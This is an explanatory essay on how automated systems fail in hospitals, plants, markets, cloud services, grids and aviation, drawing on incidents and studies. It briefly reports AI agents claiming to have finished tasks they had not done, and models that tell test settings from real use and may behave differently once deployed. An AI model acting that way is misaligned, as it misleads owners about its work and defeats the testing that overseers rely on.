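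*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The researchers counted an alert whenever a patient's score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

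The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

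The model is most useful to a hospital when it identifies patients with sepsis whose doctors have not given them antibiotics in time. It identified 183 such patients, 7% of all sepsis cases. In the other cases it caught, the doctors had already acted.

Some of the shortfall may come from distribution shift, since the patients and record-keeping at one university hospital differ from those at the three original health systems. Some of it looks more like a wrong specification, because the original model's inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using more than 77,000 hospital stays. When they included scores from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. The figure fell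 to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, because much of what the model "predicted" was what doctors had already noticed.

Epic objected that the 2021 study did not reflect the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In 2022 it released a new version that used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. The 2021 figures describe the old version at one hospital system and should not be applied to the current version. But by advising hospitals to train the model locally, Epic conceded the main point, that accuracy in one hospital may not carry over to another.

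### Language models on plant tasks

Large language models are trained on far more varied data than models that score sepsis risk or forecast demand, so fewer situations are entirely new to them. They also introduce a different kind of error, because a model that lacks the information it needs may produce a plausible answer, such as a made-up pump reading that looks just like a real one.

In *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Lin and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested agents built on such models with about 140 tasks involving the chillers and air-handling units that cool a data centre. Tasks included retrieving sensor readings, deciding which sensor would reveal a given fault, looking for anomalies and drafting repair orders. The best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, completed roughly two-thirds of the tasks. Some agents reported finishing work they had not done, which is worse than an open failure because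 nobody knows to check.

Newer models would probably do better, as GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. The tasks were also closer to maintenance than to live control, and the agents could not damage anything. The result shows why an owner should check the equipment when an agent reports that a job is done, but it does not measure how often a model would fail in a control room.

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, joined by partner agencies from five other countries, advised keeping language models out of safety decisions. They warned that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that invented data could lead operators to run equipment in unsafe conditions. The advice is based on expert judgement rather than an experiment. It does not rule out other uses, such as searching manuals or drafting reports.

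### Why most alarms for a rare fault are false

The pump alarm gave about ten false warnings for each real one because faults had a low base rate, meaning they were rare. The rarer the fault, the larger the share of alarms that are false.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal readings. The fault is present in one reading out of 10,000. Over a million readings, the results would look like this:

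| | Fault present | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, which is about 1%. The general formula, with *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of faults caught and *f* for the share of normal readings that set off an alarm, is:

share of alarms that are real = *sp* ÷ [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

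At one reading a minute, this detector would sound about 14 false alarms a day and find a real fault about once a week. Raising its sensitivity from 99% to 100% would hardly help. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

The detector is still useful. An alarm raises the chance of a fault from 0.01% to about 1%, and only one of the 989,902 quiet readings misses a fault. Its value depends on what an alarm triggers. If an alarm closed a shut-off valve, about 99 of every 100 shutdowns would be unnecessary. If it prompted a second check by an equally good detector with unrelated errors, about half of the alarms confirmed by the second detector would be real. If both detectors read the same faulty sensor, their agreement would add no evidence.

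Vendors often describe such a detector as "99% accurate", which is true but not very useful to a buyer, who also needs to know how often the fault occurs at that plant and how many false alarms to expect in a week. The same detector would look almost perfect on a test set in which half the readings contain faults.

### What a failure-free record can support

Owners often cite a long run without failures as evidence that a system is safe. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how strong this evidence is. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n* per hour.

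The rule comes from calculating the chance that a system runs for *n* hours without a failure. If the chance of failure in any hour is *r*, that chance is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. It equals 5% when *rn* = 3.0, so a system with a higher failure rate would get through *n* hours without a failure less than one time in 20.

For a controller with 30,000 failure-free hours, the limit is 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 failure in 10,000 hours. One controller would need almost three and a half years of continuous running to build that record. A year has 8,760 hours, so the record does not rule out a failure rate of nearly one a year. A company that installed the controller at ten plants could not rule out about nine failures a year in total.

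In aviation, a "hazardous" failure should occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate from a failure-free record alone would take 30 million hours, or more than 3,400 years of continuous operation for a single machine. The whole 737 MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours when Lion Air 610 crashed. Even without a dangerous failure, that record could have shown only that such failures occur less than about once in 167,000 hours.

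The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same. Thirty thousand hours of operation with clear river water show little about how a controller handles ash, and a record without sensor faults does not show how it would respond to one. Software updates and continuous learning also make the old record less relevant to the current program. The rule also depends on failures being counted accurately. If nobody checked the doses afterwards, a record of no failures may have missed some.

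For rare and serious failures, owners need other evidence. They can feed false readings to the controller in a simulator and work out what each fault would do on its own. They can also add safeguards, such as an independent sensor, that do not rely on the controller being right.

### People make mistakes too, and models are improving

Many engineers would reply that this standard is unfair to automation, because people make mistakes too. The mechanic who fitted the faulty sensor and the captain who left the crucial switches out of his log both contributed to the Lion Air crash. A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 hours may be much safer than the person it replaces.

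It is right to compare automated systems with human operators, but the comparison has to cover unusual conditions as well as normal ones. On a normal day, an automated controller may hold a water plant's chlorine dose more steadily than any person could. During a wildfire, an operator who has never seen ash in the water can still smell the smoke, phone the plant upstream and order extra samples. People's responses vary, which is a weakness in routine work but sometimes an advantage in an emergency. On three 737 MAX flights, the software responded the same way to the same kind of false sensor reading, while the crews responded differently and one of them regained control.

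The sepsis study suggests that comparing a hospital's care with and without the risk score is more useful than comparing doctors with the score, since doctors will treat patients either way. The hospital needs to know how many more patients it would treat in time if it used the score, and how many hours staff would spend on false alerts.

There is good evidence that AI models are improving. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. Newer models have advanced since then. The report also described performance as "jagged" because leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, such as reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work, both of which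 matter in a plant.

Better models should reduce some of the failures described here. Broader training data leaves fewer conditions that are entirely new, and a capable model might detect that a sensor reading is wrong when it shows a wing tilting by 60 degrees in under a second. But a few lines of conventional code comparing two sensors could detect the same error, and an engineer could test that code completely. Greater ability helps less when the specification is wrong, because a stronger optimiser given the wrong chlorine target will reach that target more efficiently.

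Evidence from older models also becomes less useful as models improve, because each new model needs its own record. A plant that replaces its model every few months may never accumulate 30,000 hours with any one of them. Testing beforehand can only partly make up for the missing hours. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a model may behave differently once it is connected to the plant.

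## How one automated error spreads through connected systems

How much harm an error does depends largely on what the faulty system is connected to. If a program puts too much chlorine into one storage tank, an operator can shut off that tank and supply the town from another. In connected systems, operators often can't contain an error this way, because it passes quickly from one part to the next or repeats at many sites at once.

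Six failures between 2012 and 2026 show how an automated error spreads through connected systems. AI had a reported role in only one of them, in which driverless cars stalled during a power cut. Famous failures like these cannot show how often errors spread, because few people investigate an error that stays where it began, but they are better evidence of how errors spread and what stops them.

### Complexity and tight coupling

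The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the classic account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that two properties make a system prone to them. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. For example, a leaking pipe might drip onto the cable of an unrelated instrument and cause a false reading in the control room.

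The second property is tight coupling, a connection between parts that leaves little time or slack to stop a fault in one from affecting the next. A water plant that pumps straight into the mains is tightly coupled to its customers, but a tank holding a day's supply loosens the coupling.

Perrow thought organisations could manage either complexity or tight coupling alone. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand, while a university is complex but has plenty of slack. A nuclear plant has both properties, so he expected serious accidents there to be rare but unavoidable. Extra safety devices might not help, since each one adds parts that can interact. He also saw a conflict in how to run such a plant, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow strict central instructions immediately.

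From the late 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged this view. They studied organisations they called high-reliability, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which had operated for years with remarkably few serious accidents. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes. They followed strict procedures in routine work, but in an emergency, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem. This suggests that an organisation can combine the two management styles that Perrow thought incompatible.

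The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found a series of close calls and mostly agreed with Perrow.

Both theories are hard to test. An accident seems to confirm Perrow's, but decades of safe operation don't clearly refute it, because the accident may simply not have happened yet. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to tell whether others could copy them. Their practices are also expensive. An aircraft carrier has a large crew that rehearses every day, whereas some utilities are buying AI because they are short of staff. The practices also depend on people having time to act. A landing officer has time to wave off an approaching aircraft, but a share purchase that takes a few milliseconds is too fast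 for anyone to stop.

### Why a backup may fail with the original

Engineers usually protect a critical function by installing a backup. This works well if the two units fail for unrelated reasons. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly separate parts fail from a shared cause, such as a flood, a faulty software update or a mistake by the technician who services them all.

Nuclear engineers developed a simple way to estimate the effect in the 1970s. Let *q* be the chance that one unit fails when needed, and let β, the "beta factor", be the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause and therefore disable both units. Then:

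chance that both fail = β*q* + [(1 − β)*q*]²

Suppose each unit fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, β is zero and both units fail together once in a million demands. If 10% of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. The second term, 0.0009², is less than one in a million and hardly matters. The 10% overlap therefore makes the units about 100 times more likely to fail together.

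| Failures with a shared cause (β) | Two units all fail | Three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When β is 10%, a third unit of the same kind adds almost no reliability. The owner would gain more by making the units less alike, perhaps with a different manufacturer, power supply or method of measurement. β is hard to estimate because double failures are too rare for one plant to have much data on them. The formula also assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, which is sometimes too pessimistic.

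A backup can fail along with the main system if both rely on the same data, as an FAA outage in January 2023 showed. The FAA's Notice to Air Missions system, a conventional computer system with parts up to 30 years old, warns pilots of hazards such as closed runways. It began to fail on a Tuesday night, after contractors had damaged a data file. Technicians switched to the backup, but it was trying to read the same damaged data and failed too, according to an unnamed source in Fortune's *FAA says computer failure that grounded thousands of flights was caused by 2 contractors*. Restoring the system required a complete shutdown, so the FAA halted departures nationwide for roughly 90 minutes on Wednesday morning. Airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights.

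That backup might have worked if a computer had broken, but β was effectively 100% for damaged data. The FAA later concluded that the contractors had deleted the files by accident, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026).

### Knight Capital

A fast machine can do great damage by repeating an error, even if the error never passes to another organisation. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router. The router was conventional software that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

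The US stock market regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) traces the fault to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old function. In 2012, its engineers wrote new code that reused the signal that had once switched the function on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

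When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth responded to the signal by running the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares and eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

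Knight's staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limits, sound alerts or keep up with such heavy trading. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old function too. Losses grew until Knight stopped the orders. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

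Knight had almost an hour and a half to prevent all of this before trading began. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the old function, and the market did not open until 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They had very little time to intervene once trading began.

### The AWS outage

Perrow's point that safety devices can interact badly applies closely to the failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS rents computing power and storage to other organisations. The fault was in conventional automation that updates an address record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs cannot find the database without a valid address.

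One program, the Planner, draws up new address plans. Three others, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three in separate locations so that the loss of one does not stop the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two of them interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
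2. The Planner meanwhile issued many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its own plan, which by then was much older. Its check was out of date, so nothing prevented it from overwriting the newer plan.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into use.
5. The address record was now empty, and the deletion had left the system in a state that blocked every Enactor from applying another plan.

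Checking that the plan was still the newest immediately before each change would have addressed step 3. Each step was reasonable by itself, and the fault appeared only when the timing was unlucky. The spare Enactors protected AWS against a broken machine, but running several at once made this failure possible.

Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began. Other services did not recover with the database. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost regular contact with many of them and now tried to re-establish it with all of them at once. There were so many attempts that they expired before finishing and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, which cleared the queue.

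Newly started servers then came into use before they had received their network settings. Automatic health checks classified working equipment as faulty and removed it from service, which reduced capacity. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Most services were back to normal by 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the first failure. AWS gave no figure for its customers' losses.

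Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. Being in another region gave less protection when a service there relied on Virginia, the affected region. A defect that created this kind of reliance prevented some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, from running queries in any region.

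### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Many machines can come to depend on the same people for help. Waymo's driverless taxis use AI to drive, and they sometimes send requests to remote workers to confirm what the cars have detected. These requests usually arrive at different times. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and cars across the city encountered dark traffic lights at the same time.

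Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but some requested confirmation first. The requests backed up, and those cars waited in the road.

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly a backlog can build. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request for help once every two hours, and each request takes a worker one minute. About eight workers are busy at any time, so a staff of 70 is more than enough. If a blackout makes each car send a request every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute. The workers can answer only 70, so the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a person. Stopped cars also block others, which may then need help too.

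Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Because one car can stop several times, the number of stalled cars may be lower than the 1,500 or more that some accounts give. Crews moved just over 60 cars by hand, roughly one for every 25 stops, so most cars eventually continued by themselves.

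The SFCTA, the city's transport planning agency, says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The disruption lasted overnight and into the next day. Waymo ended it by pausing its service, telling cars to pull over and bringing them back to its depots in waves.

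Experts disagree somewhat about what failed. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some cars were blocking others and suggests that treating each car as independent makes such a jam hard to clear. Waymo told the city that it could bring in more remote workers when demand rose, but at the hearing it declined to say when its capacity would increase. KQED reports that it employed 70 remote workers for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars.

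Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a safety measure in its early days, when it had fewer cars. Asking a person was sensible for any one car at a junction, but it stopped being safe when hundreds of cars depended on the same small group of people.

### Two cascades with no reported AI role

Similar failures also happen without AI. On 13 November 2026, the FAA again halted flights nationwide, this time for more than four hours. Two remote sites, in Texas and Arkansas, had overwhelmed older equipment on the FAA's network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The instability reached 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*.

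A contractor had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. The contractor stopped the flood by blocking traffic from both places, and technicians then disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. Some radio and radar kept working, so controllers could guide nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air to a landing. Counts of that day's cancellations range from about 9,100 to 12,500, and the ground stop did not cause them all.

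Investigators have not determined the cause. *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the router's manufacturer says its products "did not fail". If so, that would point to the installation or configuration. Some people suspected an AI-assisted traffic tool that the FAA had also begun introducing. Texas Public Radio reported that the tool's maker denied any connection, and nothing published so far contradicts the denial.

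The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 spread through the physical grid. As in the North American blackout of 2003, equipment that disconnected to protect itself made conditions worse for the equipment that remained, but this time the problem was that the voltage rose too high. Power stations help to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth on an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A generator disconnects when the voltage passes a set limit. The grid then loses whatever absorption that generator provided, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

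ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, describes the sequence of disconnections in the Iberian blackout. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts across several provinces followed within about a second. These losses equaled about 8% of the Spanish demand that the blackout eventually cut off. By 12:33:21, every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected, and the whole peninsula lost power.

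Automatic emergency schemes cut off customers to save the grid, as designed, but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Cutting demand helps when there is too little power, but it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Operators had shunt reactors, which lower voltage by absorbing reactive power, but switched them by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators could not connect the rest in time.

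Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control and differences in how operators regulate voltage, and AI is not among them. The manual switching is also a reason to be cautious about the argument against automation, because an automatic response could have acted in seconds.

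### How much warning there was

The six incidents support the second premise, although "quickly" fits some stages better than others.

| Incident | Warning before serious harm | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 89 minutes of unread e-mails | About 45 minutes | Knight stopped the orders |
| US flight notices, 2023 | Overnight faults | About 90 minutes with no departures | Complete shutdown and restart |
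| AWS, 2025 | None reported | More than 14 hours | Manual repair, limits on work, restarts |
| Waymo, 2025 | The power cut itself | Overnight and into the next day | Waymo paused the service |
| US ground stop, 2026 | Not yet established | More than four hours | Blocking two sites |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About two hours of unusual voltage changes | 12 to 16 hours | Operators rebuilt the supply |

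The harm often arrived within seconds or minutes, but in at least three cases there had been signs for an hour or more that people had either not read or misjudged. Faster detection would have helped Knight more than a faster response. In Spain, by contrast, the signs were visible, but the final stage left about 24 seconds to act, too little time for people to confer, even by phone.

In most cases people limited the damage before they fully understood the fault, by stopping the router, parking the cars or blocking the two sites. An owner who has to diagnose a problem before disconnecting anything will probably lose time needed to limit the damage.

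### When many operators use the same AI models

AI could also connect organisations that share no pipes or cables. Two water companies, for example, may make the same mistake on the same day because both use the same model. Thapa and colleagues argue that shared models, data and suppliers can expose otherwise independent organisations to one fault, and that a map of physical connections would not reveal this shared risk. They describe how such failures could happen but do not measure how often they do.

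Good evidence now shows that different language models make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a job-application screening task. On one test set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match about a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

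*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar, and that a model used as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it. A utility that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

The 60% figure measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. It shouldn't be read as a beta factor, which concerns how often both fail in the first place. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, because one wrong option may be especially tempting or the official answer may be mistaken. And because these were written tests, they are weak evidence of how often two controllers would fail together in real plants, a rate nobody appears to have published.

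Better models could reduce joint failures even while their errors become more alike. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time, and the second is wrong in 30% of the cases the first gets wrong, so they fail together in 3% of cases. If both improve to a 1% error rate but the overlap doubles to 60%, they fail together in 0.6% of cases, even though the second model now catches 40% of the first one's mistakes instead of 70%. Owners who keep adding similar models will reach the same limit as those who keep adding identical backups.

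Local conditions also matter. The same chlorine model installed in 50 towns would receive 50 different sets of readings, so a fault that depends on muddy water might appear in only one town. The plants would fail together if something affected them all, such as a regional drought or a software update. Waymo's cars ran similar software every day, but the blackout made so many of them need help at the same time.

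### What shared systems are good for

Sharing has large benefits, including some for safety. After the outage, AWS switched off the faulty DynamoDB automation worldwide, without waiting for the fault to appear in other regions. Waymo says it can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, and cars that receive the message can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting help. A city would have to reach each human driver individually. A small water company would also struggle to find and fix a rare software fault alone, but a supplier with hundreds of customers might find it at one plant and fix it at all the plants it supplies.

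Suppose 100 towns each run their own controller, and each controller fails for one day every ten years. Together they average ten town-days of failure a year. A better-maintained shared controller might fail for only one day every 50 years, but it would fail in all 100 towns at once. That averages two town-days a year, one-fifth as many.

Whether towns should share a system depends on how the harm grows when they all fail together. If one town loses its water, its neighbours can send tankers, engineers and bottled water, but if 100 towns lose theirs on the same day, there may be nobody to send help. A shared system is probably the better choice for billing software, since 100 towns can all send their bills a day late. For disinfection, a shared system could be more dangerous than separate ones even if it fails less often, because a failure could affect every town at once.

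A mistake can reach every site as quickly as a repair when both go through the same channel, as Knight's staff found when they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Suppliers can reduce that risk by releasing changes in stages. Towns that share a controller can still keep a fallback that runs on different software and reads a separate sensor, so that a bad update does not disable both.

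## Why people supervising automation often cannot take over in time

A fallback that depends on a person works only if that person can take over before the harm is done. The third premise is that supervisors often cannot. Psychologists who study automation have given reasons for this since the 1980s. Later evidence from accident investigations and experiments supports most of those reasons and complicates a few.

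### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft run by conventional automation, gives the classic explanation. It traces the problem to designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

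Operators who mostly monitor a process lose practice at controlling it. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while novices overcorrect and make it swing above and below the target. This sense of timing fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching screens may control the plant like a novice. During a fault, the operator also has trouble telling whether an odd response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

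Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades. People learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and they forget most of what they learn only in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. To take over, operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. On manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

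Finally, operators get the hardest cases, because they take over when something has gone wrong, and that tends to call for unusual actions. Taking over requires someone more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has made the available operator less skilled.

Monitoring an automated system does not ensure that operators can take over in time. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do this monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check each decision a computer makes, because its owner probably installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a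 person can.

Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. If a chlorine pump is wearing out, the controller runs it faster to compensate, and the chlorine level stays on target until the pump reaches full speed. By the time the operator sees the level fall, the pump may be close to failing.

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own. She explains why takeovers should be difficult but does not estimate how often they fail.

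### Comparing the response with the window

A takeover succeeds only if the whole response fits inside the intervention window:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < intervention window

The time to act includes any delay before the action takes effect. Suppose badly dosed water will leave a storage tank in four hours. An alarm sounds after 10 minutes, staff need 45 minutes to find the fouled analyser, a manager takes 15 minutes to agree to cut off the supply, and a technician takes 30 minutes to reach the valve and close it. The total is 100 minutes, well under four hours. If there is no alarm and staff first learn of the problem from a laboratory result after three hours, the same 90-minute response will finish half an hour too late.

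The slowest responses matter more than the typical one. If half of all crews respond within two minutes but one in ten takes longer than six, a six-minute window will be too short for one crew in ten. Designers can also leave too little time for diagnosis, as Boeing did when it assumed that 737 MAX pilots would respond within three seconds.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people without electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The software involved was conventional. The people running the grid relied on automated alarms to notice when something changed.

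The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14. FirstEnergy had no second alarm to signal that the program had failed. At 14:41 the main server failed and the stalled program moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages about the servers, restarted one of them at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still silent. Wall charts kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, and there is no record that anyone noticed.

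To correct an error, an analyst at the regional coordinator that should have warned FirstEnergy had switched off the automatic schedule for a program that assesses the state of the grid. He fixed the error but forgot to switch the schedule back on before going to lunch.

Between 15:05 and 15:41, FirstEnergy lost three high-voltage lines when they touched overgrown trees. Neighbouring companies and power stations had been phoning to report signs of trouble. When one utility called a second time about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. At 15:42 another operator finally told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick."

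By about 15:46, the only way to prevent the blackout would have been to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, and even that may have been too late. The operators had about 41 minutes from the loss of the first line, and 37 of them passed before anyone in the control room recognised that the computers had failed. Cutting demand would also have been slow, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and would have had to send people out to disconnect the rest.

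Most of the data reaching the control room was still valid, so operators could have searched the screens by hand if they had known that the alarms had stopped. At times, though, a screen took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The failure was harder to notice because the control room had no wall map of the grid, some operators sat across the hall from others, they kept separate handwritten logs, and none had trained for an emergency on a simulator. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the organisation responsible for the North American grid's reliability, rejects the idea that a failed alarm processor caused the blackout and blames human and organisational decisions. On that view, FirstEnergy could have made its operators much better supervisors.

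### Air France 447

The crew of Air France 447 knew immediately that something was wrong but never worked out what. The Airbus A330, which had conventional automation rather than AI, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the BEA, France's air accident investigator, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots in control while the captain was resting.

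Within about 20 seconds, the pilot flying had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators attributed his excessive control movements to the "startle effect" and the emotional shock of the disconnection. The left-hand display showed the correct speed again after 29 seconds, but by then the aircraft was slowing as it climbed.

A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying kept raising the nose, although only lowering it could have restored safe flight. The captain returned at about the time the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. The time in which the crew could reliably have recovered ended well before the impact, because holding the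 nose up made recovery uncertain and then perhaps impossible.

The cockpit's alerts and displays made the fault hard to diagnose. A different alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The screen listed the fault's consequences one after another but showed no message that the speed readings were unreliable. At times, a guidance display indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The BEA thinks he may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. The stall warning stopped when the speed readings became invalid and started again after he lowered the nose, even though lowering it was the correct action.

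Crews on earlier flights had survived losing their speed readings while cruising. The BEA reviewed those flights and found that the crews did not seem to use the emergency manoeuvre either, and that they often doubted the stall warning. The fault was usually survivable, so a safety case based on those flights would have looked sound.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car using AI to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour with a safety driver behind the wheel.

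The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

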